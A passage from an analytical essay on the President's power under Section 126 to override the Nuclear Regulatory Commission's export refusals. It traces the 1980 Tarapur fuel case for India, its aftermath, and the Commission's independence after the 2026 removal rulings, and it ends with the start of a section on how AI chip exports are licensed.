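If Congress's veto is void, the President's power to override the Commission may be void too. That depends on severability, the legal question of how much of a law to keep when a court strikes down part of it. If the veto is severable, the President can still override the Commission, but must still explain the order to Congress and wait sixty days. If it is not, the President loses the override power, and the Commission's refusal is final unless Congress passes a new law.

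Justice William Rehnquist, joined by White, argued against severing in his *Chadha* dissent. He said Congress had let the Attorney General suspend deportations only on condition that it could reverse the suspensions, and would not have wanted the power to survive without the condition. The argument fits Section 126 at least as well. Congress let the President override an independent commission, and in the same sentence reserved the power to overturn his decision. Striking out only the second half would give the President a power that Congress never voted for. At least one court soon accepted this kind of reasoning. In 1983, as Franck and Bob note, a federal court in Mississippi held that a legislative veto could make an entire statute unconstitutional, even if Congress had never used the veto.

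The Supreme Court, however, severed the veto in *Chadha* itself and kept the power to suspend deportations. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), it did the same with a veto in the law that deregulated the airlines. The Court did not rule that every such veto is severable, but the Congressional Research Service found that lower courts have generally severed them since. Judges also try to avoid striking down more of a law than they must.

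Two considerations suggest that the President's override in Section 126 could survive without the congressional veto. First, the rest of the section would still work. The President would report to Congress and wait, and the Court in *Chadha* approved of laws with that pattern. Sixty days would give members time to question officials, extract promises of the kind Muskie made, or pass a joint resolution. Second, without the override, five commissioners could block an export that the President thought essential to national security, which Congress plainly did not intend. Even Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford had relied on the override when they defended their strict reading of the law.

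Carter's reservations provide some further support. The word "still" in his signing statement suggests that he had raised them before Congress passed the Act. If so, members knew that the veto might be invalid and gave him the override anyway. But they may have thought he was wrong, which weakens this evidence.

A court would therefore probably keep the override and strike down the veto. That would preserve more of the 1978 bargain than striking down both, though neither result would match it. Only Congress would lose, because the President would keep the override without the veto that Congress had attached to it.

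Congress can guard against this when it writes a law. When it handed Washington's airports to a new authority in 1986, it gave a board of nine members of Congress a veto over major decisions. It also included a clause, which Section 126 lacks, providing that if a court stopped the board from acting, the authority could not make any decision that needed the board's review. After the Supreme Court struck down the board, Congress had to rewrite the law.

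### The votes a joint resolution would have needed

The 1980 votes give a rough measure of what Congress lost. Suppose Section 126 had already required a joint resolution, Carter had vetoed it, and the same members had voted the same way on an override. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each house.

Opponents of the export won 298 of 396 votes in the House, 34 more than the 264 they would have needed for a two-thirds majority. In the Senate they won 46 of 94, 17 short of the 63 they would have needed.

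| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for disapproval | 298 | 46 |
| Votes against | 98 | 48 |
| Needed to pass a concurrent resolution | 199 | 48 |
| Needed to override a veto | 264 | 63 |
| Margin on a veto override | 34 over | 17 short |

If all six absent senators had voted for disapproval, the count would have been 52–48, enough for the Senate to adopt a concurrent resolution but 15 votes short of the 67 needed to override a veto.

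Under the law as it stood, Carter needed the votes of 47 of the 94 senators to save the export. If the law had required a joint resolution, which he could veto, he would have needed only 32. Stopping him would then have taken seventeen changed votes in the Senate instead of two. These figures assume that members would have voted the same way under a different rule, which is doubtful. Some might have voted for disapproval more freely if they expected a veto to block it, and others might have been reluctant to humiliate a President of their own party by overriding him.

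The timing would also have helped Carter if a joint resolution had been required. Both houses had to act before the end of September, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sale of A-fuel to India in congressional turndown*, and the Senate voted on the 24th. The Constitution gives a President ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider a bill, so Carter could have held the resolution into October. By then the sixty days would have run out, and the first load could have left before either house voted on his veto. Congress could still have stopped whatever had not yet shipped. Some newer laws address this problem by extending the waiting period once Congress passes a joint resolution, although the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether such extensions are constitutional.

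The difference would not have changed the result in 1980, because the resolution failed to get even a simple majority in the Senate. But Carter's administration might well have conceded less. It promised to hold back the second load, to consult Congress about it and to make no further sales without full-scope safeguards while it was struggling to find 47 votes. If it had needed only 32, it would have had much less reason to promise anything.

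## Whether the override achieved its aims

Carter won the Senate vote in September 1980, but India seems to have received only half the fuel his order had authorized. Within two years the United States had arranged for France to supply Tarapur instead, and Washington and New Delhi were again quarrelling over the used fuel.

### One load out of two

The day after the vote, the American ambassador forwarded a statement in which the Indian government thanked Carter and Muskie. The government also said it hoped the Senate's decision would help cooperation continue, according to the Office of the Historian.

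The first load left within about four months. On 5 February 1981, Senator John Glenn wrote to the new President, Ronald Reagan, that one load had gone and urged him to hold back the other until India gave assurances about safeguards and the used fuel. Glenn later had the letter printed in the Congressional Record (1983). In April 1981, P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's external affairs minister, told the lower house of parliament that the first load had arrived and the second had not. Washington had also not acted on India's September 1980 request for more fuel. Rao's statement is in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981).

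In October 1982 Rao told the upper house that the second load "did not come", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). By then the United States had proposed a different supplier, and there is no sign that it ever sent the fuel. Carter's order permitted the export but did not require it, and his memorandum of October 1980 let the administration choose the timing. Reagan could therefore leave the fuel in the United States without revoking the order.

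Soon after the Senate vote, Indian officials began to claim that they could reprocess the American fuel without American consent and end safeguards at Tarapur in 1993. V. N. Meckoni, who directed the Tarapur safety group, told the Washington Post that there was "no question of permission from the U.S." Glenn wrote to Reagan that such statements undercut much of the case for the shipment, which was meant to preserve American controls on the used fuel.

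In talks on 16 and 17 April 1981, American officials told an Indian delegation that US law left no hope of further fuel and suggested an "amicable termination" of the 1963 agreement. An Indian newspaper reported that Washington had already decided to end the agreement on its own while keeping control of the used fuel. NZPA's *U.S. ‘has cut Indian N-link’*, a news agency summary of that report, quotes an Indian diplomat who compared this to demanding a divorce and forbidding the other party to remarry. Rao denied that the United States had ended the agreement unilaterally.

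### French fuel under the American agreement

In July 1982, the month of Indira Gandhi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed that France take over the fuel supply. The 1963 agreement and the 1971 safeguards agreement would otherwise stay the same. France could do this because it had no law like the NNPA.

American aims for Gandhi's visit were modest. *Indira Gandhi Visit*, a State Department memorandum (Wolfowitz, 1982), described them as "by and large negative". The United States wanted to prevent worse relations between India and Pakistan, a closer Indian alignment with the Soviet Union, and further work on nuclear weapons. Wolfowitz also wanted Reagan to state clearly that the United States opposed unauthorized reprocessing, partly to protect the administration from critics in Congress.

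India needed the fuel because Tarapur was running far below capacity. An Indian editorial, *Making A Mess*, added that Gandhi wanted better relations with Reagan, and that the Americans were reportedly so eager to get rid of the problem that they had handed over a draft agreement. The editorial argued that India had rushed into the deal and might now fall out with France as well.

That fear had some basis. Rao said France accepted that India could reprocess its fuel but then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, which India refused. The two countries announced a deal that November, and French fuel reached India in May 1983. Glenn complained that Washington had approved the deal without insisting on permanent safeguards or on a say in reprocessing.

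The arrangement gave India the fuel that Carter's override had been meant to provide. It needed no American export licence because the uranium was French and therefore outside the Commission's authority.

### The spare parts dispute of 1983

Tarapur also needed parts. Damaged fuel had contaminated the cooling water, and workers were receiving high doses of radiation. Between May 1980 and March 1981, American companies had filed six applications to export parts, but the executive branch had not sent the Commission its judgment on them. Some of the applications had been pending for more than three years by July 1983, when the Nuclear Control Institute (1983) and five other groups petitioned the Commission for a hearing.

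The groups had held back until then because they expected the executive branch to withhold its views indefinitely. They changed their minds on 30 June, when Secretary of State George Shultz announced an agreement with India. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983) reported that the United States would supply safety-related parts if India could not get them elsewhere.

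The petitioners argued that the Commission still could not make the findings it had been unable to make in 1980. The criteria for parts require safeguards with no end date, and India would not promise any after 1993. That August, Glenn and eight others introduced a Senate resolution that would have required, as minimum conditions for the parts, permanent safeguards at Tarapur and reliable assurances that India would not explode another device. Glenn also doubted the safety argument. The administration's own experts had told his staff that, even apart from the missing parts, the Tarapur reactors were much less safe than the worst plants operating in the United States.

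The Reagan administration looked for suppliers in Europe and Japan, and Reagan never issued an override for the parts.

### Later suppliers and the station today

French supply ended with the American agreement. In July 1993, Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported that France would not continue after the arrangement expired in October. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr, 2011), a report for Congress, gives 1995 instead, but the 1993 article is closer to the events. Talks between India and the United States over the Tarapur fuel were still deadlocked in October 1993, according to Kanavi (1993).

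By then the main exporting countries had adopted the American rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which they agree on common export guidelines, made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992. China, which did not join the group until 2004, supplied Tarapur next. Russia was a member but began deliveries in 2001, claiming an exception for safety. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the State Department accused Russia of violating its non-proliferation commitments. The other members also objected so strongly that Russia stopped deliveries in 2004, though it agreed to resume them in 2006.

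By July 2005 the American position had changed, and President George W. Bush promised India "expeditious consideration of fuel supplies" for Tarapur. After the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its rules in 2008, Russia made another deal to supply the station, according to World Nuclear News' *India's first large uranium deal*.

The two American reactors have outlasted the 1963 agreement by more than thirty years. Their operator replaced the pipes that recirculate the cooling water and added safety systems during the shutdown that began in 2020. World Nuclear News reported that India's regulator let the first unit restart in December 2025 and the second in May 2026, and allowed the second to run for another ten years.

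### The exemption that Congress enacted

Bush needed Congress to change the law before American companies could resume nuclear trade with India. An Act of December 2006 (*22 USC 8003*) let the President waive the full-scope safeguards condition for exports to India. It also let him waive the rule that cuts off exports to countries that test nuclear devices, but only for anything India had done before 18 July 2005.

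Kerr lists seven conditions that India and other parties had to meet first. For example, India had to produce a credible plan to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, the IAEA's board had to approve a new safeguards agreement, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had to agree by consensus to its own exemption. Bush reported in September 2008 that they had met all seven. The House approved the cooperation agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13, and it took effect on 6 December 2008.

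Under the 2008 Act, the Commission could not license exports to India until the President certified that the new safeguards were in force, which Barack Obama did in February 2010. The Commission could then license fuel for India by the ordinary procedure, because its main reason for refusing in 1980 no longer applied. Carter's order had covered seven applications without changing the rule. Bush later changed it for India alone, which took more than three years and required both houses of Congress to vote in favour.

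### The predictions of 1980 and what followed

| Question | Case for the exports in 1980 | Case against | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scope safeguards in India | Supply would keep the talks going | Earlier concessions had achieved nothing | India never accepted them; it agreed to safeguards on civilian plants in a separate deal that took effect in 2009 |
| Further nuclear tests | Continued influence might restrain India and Pakistan | Gandhi had not ruled out more explosions | India tested several weapons in 1998 |
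| Reprocessing of American fuel | A refusal might lead India to reprocess it | Each shipment would add to the plutonium at stake | India claimed the right by early 1981 but is not known to have used it without American consent |
| Safeguards after 1993 | Supply would preserve existing controls | India would consider itself free in 1993 | India refused to commit itself in advance; the reactors were still under safeguards in 2005 |
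| US–India relations | Supply would strengthen ties after the invasion of Afghanistan | Fuel would not decide Indian policy towards Moscow | Brief thanks, then renewed disputes; a close partnership from 2005 |
| Other countries | The order would set no precedent | Others could ask for exceptions | No override for any other country |

No one can know what India would have done if Carter had accepted the Commission's refusal. But the United States stopped supplying fuel after one more load, so what India did next is partial evidence.

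The case for the override is strongest on reprocessing and the survival of the 1963 agreement. Rao recalled in 1982 that members of parliament had pressed the government in 1980 to abandon the agreement because no fuel was coming. He had told them it was too soon, and a shipment arrived within months. The fuel probably made that position easier to defend. But India also kept the agreement in 1981 and 1982, when the United States sent no more fuel. Rao said this was because parts of the agreement were to India's advantage. This suggests that the administration had exaggerated how quickly India would declare itself free of the agreement. It does not prove that a flat refusal in 1980 would have been harmless, because in those two later years India had an extra load of fuel in stock and, from July 1982, the prospect of French fuel.

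Safeguards at Tarapur continued after the agreement ended, but one shipment thirteen years earlier can have contributed little to that. India needed foreign fuel throughout the 1990s and had its own reasons to keep the station under inspection.

Carter's policy failed to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. But its opponents had no better plan for getting them, and American refusals after 1981 did not change India's mind either. The Bush administration argued in 2005 that past policies had not worked, which was true of both supplying the fuel and withholding it.

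The 1998 tests are weak evidence for either side. Glenn had told Reagan that India's uninspected programme would eventually produce far more weapons material than Tarapur. Pakistan also strongly influenced Indian decisions. *India's Reactions to Nuclear Developments in Pakistan*, a declassified American intelligence estimate from Gandhi's time that an online archive published in 2023, described Indian plans to answer a Pakistani test with an Indian one. India tested before Pakistan did, eighteen years after the override.

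The override improved relations between the United States and India, but only briefly. Seven months after the Senate vote, the two governments were discussing how to end the agreement, and American officials were telling Indian visitors about plans for a military relationship with Pakistan. The 2005 partnership had other causes and followed two decades in which the United States had mostly tried to keep nuclear fuel from India.

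Opponents were right that the order damaged the rule in 1980, but the damage did not spread as far as they had feared. The wider adoption of full-scope safeguards in 1992 suggests that one exception had not discredited them. The administration's promise to make no more such sales, which Reagan's officials kept, may have limited the harm. Other governments may still have asked privately for the same treatment and been refused, but the list of executive orders would not show those requests.

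### Differing judgments

Later writers disagree about the episode, largely because they disagree about what the United States could have achieved. ThePrint describes Carter's effort as a forerunner of Bush's and says both moved nuclear cooperation in a positive direction. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), an Indian commentary on the reprocessing deal, focuses on how the United States later stopped supplying fuel and left Tarapur "high and dry".

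The Wisconsin Project, an American group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought Washington had been too soft. Its *Tarapur* (1984) argued that India was already in breach by denying that its obligations would continue after 1993, and that the United States could get France to suspend deliveries until India gave way. A few years later, its *Stopping the Indian Bomb* concluded that the controls attached to American exports "have not been used wisely" and were by then hardly used.

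The group had a point about the years after 1980. If the extra load gave the United States more time, neither Carter nor Reagan used it to get a clear Indian commitment on the used fuel, and the United States gave up its best chance to demand one in the French deal. The diplomacy after the override failed in this respect, but Carter had justified the override largely by what such diplomacy might achieve.

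### Why there have been only two overrides

No President has used the override for a particular export since 1980. The notes to Section 126 in the U.S. Code contain two such orders, both issued by Carter for exports to India. The other orders listed there extended cooperation with Euratom.

Political risk is one likely reason. Carter had made several promises to avoid defeat in the Senate and had still come within two votes of it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the Reagan administration was consulting foreign suppliers of parts in 1983 specifically to avoid a clash with Congress, even though the Supreme Court had struck down the legislative veto a week earlier.

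An override is useful only when the executive branch wants an export that the Commission will not license. Few cases were as difficult as Tarapur, and the executive branch held back some doubtful exports before the Commission could rule on them. In April 1981 the executive branch told India to expect no more fuel, and for years it issued no judgment on the applications to export parts.

The Commission may also have avoided refusals that it expected a President to reverse. The Tarapur record contains little evidence of this, because the Commission could not have ruled on the parts applications without the executive branch's judgment. But a count of overrides could not reveal such caution, because a licence that commissioners granted against their better judgment would need no executive order. The count also excludes any refusals that a President accepted.

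## How independent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was, and is

How free commissioners feel to refuse an export depends partly on whether the President can dismiss them for it. In 1980, President Carter could not lawfully dismiss any of the five commissioners for voting against the Tarapur fuel export. Since June 2026, a President can very probably dismiss an NRC commissioner for any reason.

Protection from dismissal is only one part of an agency's independence. The others are fixed terms for its members, a balance between the political parties, control of its own rules and budget, its own staff and information, a duty to publish reasons, and final authority over its decisions. The Commission had most of these in 1980, at least in part, but it never had final authority over exports.

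### Terms, parties and dismissal in 1980

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave each commissioner a five-year term. One term ended each year, so a new President normally had to wait to fill a majority of the seats. No more than three commissioners could belong to the same party. Commissioners also had for-cause removal protection, meaning the President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Voting against an export was not grounds for dismissal.

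The President chose the chairman and could name a different one at any time. Joseph Hendrie was chairman in 1979 and John Ahearne in 1980, but Hendrie stayed on as a voting commissioner.

The Commission wrote its own export rules, the Part 110 regulations of 1978. It had less control over its budget, which came from Congress each year.

The Ford White House treated the Commission as independent. On 8 March 1976 Philip Buchen, counsel to President Ford, asked the Attorney General to assign a lawyer to represent the executive branch before the Commission in the first Tarapur case. In his memorandum, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2)*, Buchen warned that without prompt delivery India would have to cut the station's output and eventually shut it down. His office called officials from the State and Justice Departments, the National Security Council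 staff and the energy research agency to a meeting the next afternoon. The White House was preparing to argue its case as a participant, against three environmental groups, and the memorandum does not suggest telling the commissioners how to vote.

The commissioners sometimes deferred to foreign policy without any such pressure. In November 1977 they licensed a fuel shipment to Euratom without a public hearing, saying that delay would harm the conduct of American foreign policy.

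### Its own specialists, borrowed intelligence

The Commission had its own lawyers, export office and safeguards specialists, so its general counsel could tell it in 1980 that the State Department had misread the law. It was much weaker at gathering facts. In September 1980 the NRC told Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland that it had no independent means of collecting information on other countries' nuclear activities. It kept files from published literature, conferences and technical exchanges, but relied on the executive branch for intelligence. Many of the people who read that intelligence had also come from the executive branch. James Shea, who ran the export office, had spent eight years at the CIA and seven at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

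In the Tarapur case, for example, the NRC's staff doubted that the station needed the new fuel as soon as India said, and their doubt was one of the most useful facts in the Senate debate. But they got their first fairly complete picture of production at the Hyderabad fuel plant only after the State Department had put their questions to India.

NRC staff reviewed safeguards for every major export. They assessed how accurately a country measured its nuclear material, how it kept its accounts, and whether IAEA inspectors could detect a diversion in time. This was more thorough than the executive branch's approach, which normally relied on the IAEA's general conclusion that it had found no significant diversion anywhere it had inspected. But the NRC staff admitted that they often had "very little detailed information".

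The commissioners disagreed about how much this added. Ahearne and Hendrie thought the NRC had expertise similar to the executive branch's but far fewer people. Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford thought the NRC was the better judge of safeguards.

### A thousand licences and eight referrals

In the two years before its reply to Mathias, the NRC issued roughly 1,040 export licences, for everything from reactors to small quantities of radioactive material. It referred eight applications to the President, all for Tarapur. It denied one other application, for highly enriched uranium for a research reactor in Tehran, and returned one, for a valve for an Indian research centre, without acting on it. The executive branch had already declined to support those two exports.

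The figures understate the Commission's influence. Some exporters withdrew their applications after NRC staff or other officials warned them of problems. Bradford noted that commissioners most often raised their concerns in letters to the executive branch. The NRC said its reviews had led the government to obtain firmer assurances on several occasions.

Even so, the Commission had no power to stop an export that the executive branch wanted. A refusal only passed the decision to the President and required him to make it publicly.

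### Why the NRC kept export licensing

Around 1981 there were proposals to move export licensing into the executive branch. One argument for the move was that export licensing took time from the Commission's main job of regulating American reactors, which had become more pressing since the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

Ahearne had tried to measure this for a speech to the American Nuclear Society, titled "Does the Emperor Have Any Clothes?". In the year before the NNPA, 27 per cent of the official papers sent to commissioners concerned international matters, and 14 per cent concerned exports. In the year after it, the shares rose to 38 and 23 per cent. Mathias mistook the 38 per cent for the share of commissioners' time spent on exports, and Ahearne wrote to correct him.

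Gilinsky and Bradford rejected the method because most of the papers were routine notices that required no action from commissioners. They counted hours in meetings instead. Non-proliferation had taken 7.6 per cent of the Commission's meeting time in the 23 months since the Act, and 4.1 per cent in the most recent year. They estimated that non-proliferation used less than 1 per cent of the agency's resources. Meeting time leaves out reading and drafting, but it is the better of the two measures, and by that measure exports took little of the Commission's time away from reactor safety.

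The stronger argument for a transfer was that two sets of officials were applying the same criteria with much the same expertise. The NRC responded by pointing to its independence and quoting Senator Charles Percy, who had told the Senate in February 1978 that he wanted "a strong independent check" on the executive branch, whose agencies might overlook non-proliferation in pursuing their own interests.

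The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, completed its study of the NNPA in May 1981 and recommended selective changes to the act. Congress left licensing with the NRC. Moving it to the executive branch would have required a new law, and many members had just voted to uphold the Commission's refusal in the Tarapur case. The executive branch also had less to gain from the move because it could already override a refusal. It could also prevent the Commission from ruling by withholding its own judgment, as it did with the spare parts for Tarapur.

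### What the courts protected

Environmental groups tried to make the Commission stricter through hearings and lawsuits. In May 1976 the Commission ruled that the groups opposing the Tarapur fuel had no right to intervene, but it chose to hold a hearing anyway. It ruled the same way in 1977 on fuel for Euratom and West Germany. Two of the groups took the Tarapur dispute to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), and the State Department joined the case as a party. The case did not lead to a lasting right to a hearing. Under the NNPA, passed in 1978, the Commission decides whether a hearing would be useful.

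Groups with no right to a hearing could still ask a court to review the final decision. Six of them sought review in May 1980, after the Commission licensed Westinghouse to export a reactor to the Philippines. The reactor site was in an earthquake zone near four volcanoes. It was also about 12 miles from the Subic Bay naval base and 40 miles from Clark Air Force Base, which together had some 32,000 American service members.

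The Commission decided to consider only effects on American territory and on the "global commons", such as the high seas and Antarctica. It would not examine the danger to Filipinos or to the Americans at the bases. Bradford, who dissented, pointed out that the Commission would therefore study the effect on fish in international waters but not on American citizens living near the reactor.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the licences in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1981), but the two judges who wrote opinions agreed only on the result. Judge Malcolm Wilkey thought the Commission was right to defer to the executive branch's foreign policy judgment. He held that American safety law did not apply abroad unless Congress clearly said so, and that nuclear exports did not require an environmental impact statement for effects in another country.

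Judge Spottswood Robinson was troubled that the Commission had made "virtually no technical review" of the reactor's likely effects. But he voted to uphold the licences because the statute was unclear and courts owed great deference to an agency's reading of its own law. Like Percy, he thought Congress had intended the NRC to be a strong check on the executive branch, even though the President could overrule it. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) commented that the split had weakened the decision.

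The ruling let the Commission take a narrow view of its own job. It did not protect the Commission from the President, because nobody in the case was challenging presidential pressure. The deference that Robinson relied on has since weakened. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves.

### The orders of 2025

For decades, presidents have required executive departments to submit their most important draft rules to a White House office for review. In February 2025, Trump extended this requirement to many independent agencies through Executive Order 14215, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The order also gave the White House budget office more control over how these agencies spend their money.

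A third part of the order, which matters more for export licensing, forbids federal employees, including those of independent agencies, to advance an interpretation of the law that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. In 1980 all five commissioners rejected the State Department's view that the Tarapur fuel fell within the grace period. Under the 2025 order, Carter could have tried to settle that dispute with an opinion from the Attorney General. The Commission's doubts about India's assurances would have been harder to resolve this way, because they also depended on predicting what India would do.

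In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and gave it nine months to propose new rules. By March 2026 the NRC listed 28 completed or planned rules under the order, including the revision of the export rules. Another rule would rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety independently of the NRC's staff. The President had set the agency's agenda and timetable, though the commissioners still had to adopt the rules.

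In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden and whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the Federal Reserve

The case that decided the question of dismissal concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The FTC's five members had the same protection from removal as the NRC's. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower court, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that had upheld the same protection for the same agency.

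On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who needs subordinates to exercise it and cannot answer to voters for what they do unless he can dismiss them. In support, Roberts cited a 1789 debate in the First Congress and a 1926 decision about a postmaster whom President Wilson had dismissed. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts thought that description no longer held because the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court.

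Slaughter's defenders pointed out that Congress and Presidents had accepted independent agencies for more than a century. Roberts replied that the Court had rejected the same kind of argument in *INS v. Chadha*, when it struck down the legislative veto despite its popularity. *Chadha*'s reasoning almost certainly voided Congress's veto over nuclear exports. *Slaughter* now also casts serious doubt on the independence of the Commission that was supposed to check those exports.

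Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. Her first example of work that Congress had kept at a distance from party politics was "the management of nuclear energy", and she later named the NRC among the agencies likely to become purely executive. She also argued that the other protections depend on the one the Court had removed, because a President can cut short a fixed term at will and can defeat a rule on party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party. The FTC itself was down to two members.

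Roberts's argument about accountability is weaker for nuclear exports than for the FTC's work. A President had no power to reverse an FTC decision he disliked, so voters could reasonably wonder whom to blame. Under Section 126, the President could authorize an export himself, and in 1980 it was clear that the decision was Carter's.

The Court made an exception the same day for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' removal protection by 5–4. Cook will stay in office while her case continues, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook* (2026). Roberts again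 wrote for the majority, relying on a founding-era belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference.

The NRC would struggle to claim a similar exception. The Federal Reserve could point to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy in the country's first decades outside full presidential control, but nuclear regulation has no comparable predecessor. The NRC also makes binding rules, issues licences and penalizes companies, which is the kind of work the Court called executive.

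### What the Court left open for the NRC

The Court ruled only on the FTC, so the NRC's removal clause is still in the statute. Lawyers disagree about how much protection such clauses now give. The Troutman Energy Report described the decisions as eliminating removal protection for independent commissioners generally. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, quoted two specialists on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets. Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond said no legal doctrine now stopped a President from removing that commission's members. Ari Peskoe of Harvard noted that the ruling did not explicitly end their protection and a dismissed commissioner might still sue. Peskoe is right about the formal position, but an NRC commissioner who sued would very probably lose.

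The NRC's claim to independence may be weakest in export licensing. Even Sotomayor accepted that the courts could step in if Congress prevented the President from carrying out his constitutional role in foreign affairs. The best answer would be that the Commission does not prevent him from doing so, because Section 126 lets him override its export refusals.

The ruling's reach below the commissioners is less clear. It did not address civil servants or officials appointed by agency heads, but Jones Day, in *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), expects lawyers to argue that the President may dismiss them too. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already removed ordinary job protection from tens of thousands of policy posts across executive and independent agencies. At the NRC, this could affect the lawyers and analysts who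 give commissioners the grounds for a refusal.

Gorsuch also asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. That question applies to the NRC, because Congress gave it the power to license exports partly because it was independent. But the Court's usual remedy is to strike out the removal protection and leave the agency's powers intact. The NRC would then go on licensing exports under commissioners whom the President could dismiss. Congress would need a new law to change that, and the President could veto it.

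| Part of independence | 1980 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Five years, staggered | Unchanged in the statute, but the President can probably cut them short |
| Party balance | At most three of five from one party | Unchanged in the statute, but the President can probably dismiss the minority |
| Removal protection | Dismissal only for cause | Still in the statute, probably unenforceable |
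| Rules | Commission wrote its own | Commission writes them, subject to White House review |
| Budget | Set by Congress | Set by Congress, with more White House control over spending |
| Staff and information | Own specialists; intelligence from the executive branch | Own specialists, who may not contradict the Attorney General on the law |
| Public reasons | Required | Required |
| Last word on exports | No | No |

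### Whether a President still needs the override

If a President can dismiss commissioners who refuse an export, he may not need to overrule them in public. The two Tarapur decisions support different conclusions on this point.

In April 1978 the Commission had four members and split 2–2 on the Tarapur fuel. It needs only three members present to act. If Carter had been free to dismiss either Gilinsky or Bradford, who voted against the export, the remaining three would have approved it 2–1. The fuel would have left under an ordinary licence, and Carter would not have had to justify the export to Congress or survive the House vote that July.

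The refusal of May 1980 would have been much harder to reverse by dismissing members. All five had concluded that they could not issue the licences, so dismissing two or three would not have changed the result. Unless some of them changed their minds, Carter would have needed at least two new members, and those two would have formed a majority only if he had dismissed four of the existing five. The Senate, which was almost evenly divided over exporting the fuel, would also have had to confirm the new members, so an override was much quicker.

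A President may not need to dismiss anyone, however. Hendrie and Richard Kennedy wanted the 1980 exports to go ahead and voted against them only because of the law. The State Department had offered a weak but respectable reading of the law that exempted the fuel, and commissioners who feared for their jobs might have found it more persuasive. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor whom Clark and colleagues interviewed, sees a similar risk at the energy commission. The commission resisted Trump's efforts to favour coal in his first term, and she strongly doubts that it would do so again. Her prediction concerns a different agency, and no nuclear export case has yet tested it. But if NRC commissioners did give in to such pressure, it would be hard to detect, because the record would contain only a licence and a plausible legal opinion.

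Dismissing commissioners does not change what the law requires for a licence. New commissioners would still have to find that the export met every criterion and publish their reasons, along with any dissents. Opponents could then ask a court to review the licence, as they did over the Philippine reactor. A President who overrides a refusal does not have to claim that the export meets the criteria, so an override is safer than replacing commissioners when the buyer plainly fails one of them. It also allows the President to make one exception without weakening the criteria for everyone else, which is what Carter said he was doing.

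The reply works best where the law is clear. Where the law is doubtful or the Commission is divided, a President can now probably get a licence by dismissing one or two commissioners, or by letting them know that he might. In those cases, a public disagreement between the Commission and the President would also be most useful to Congress.

Congress could recover some of this independence without restoring removal protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies reach decisions, and suggests that Congress could require more than a simple majority. If an export licence needed four votes out of five, at least one would have to come from outside the President's party, which can hold only three seats. Dismissing the opponents would not help the President,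 because the three remaining commissioners could not issue the licence. The application would then go to the President, who would have to sign a public order to export the fuel. The rule would also slow ordinary licensing, and the President could veto the bill creating it.

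## Who decides on AI chip exports today

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), rather than an independent commission, licenses exports of American AI chips. Its head is an under secretary of commerce whom the President can dismiss at will. Donald Trump therefore did not have to override a commission's refusal when he decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

### How BIS handles an application

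The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It gives the power to control their export to the President, who acts mainly through the Secretary of Commerce and BIS. An executive order of 1995 and BIS's own regulations set out the steps:

1. A company applies online, naming the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Within nine days BIS must decide the application, return it, ask for more information, or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.
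2. Those departments have thirty days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. BIS treats silence as no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, on which they and Commerce all sit. Its chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, has fourteen days to decide.
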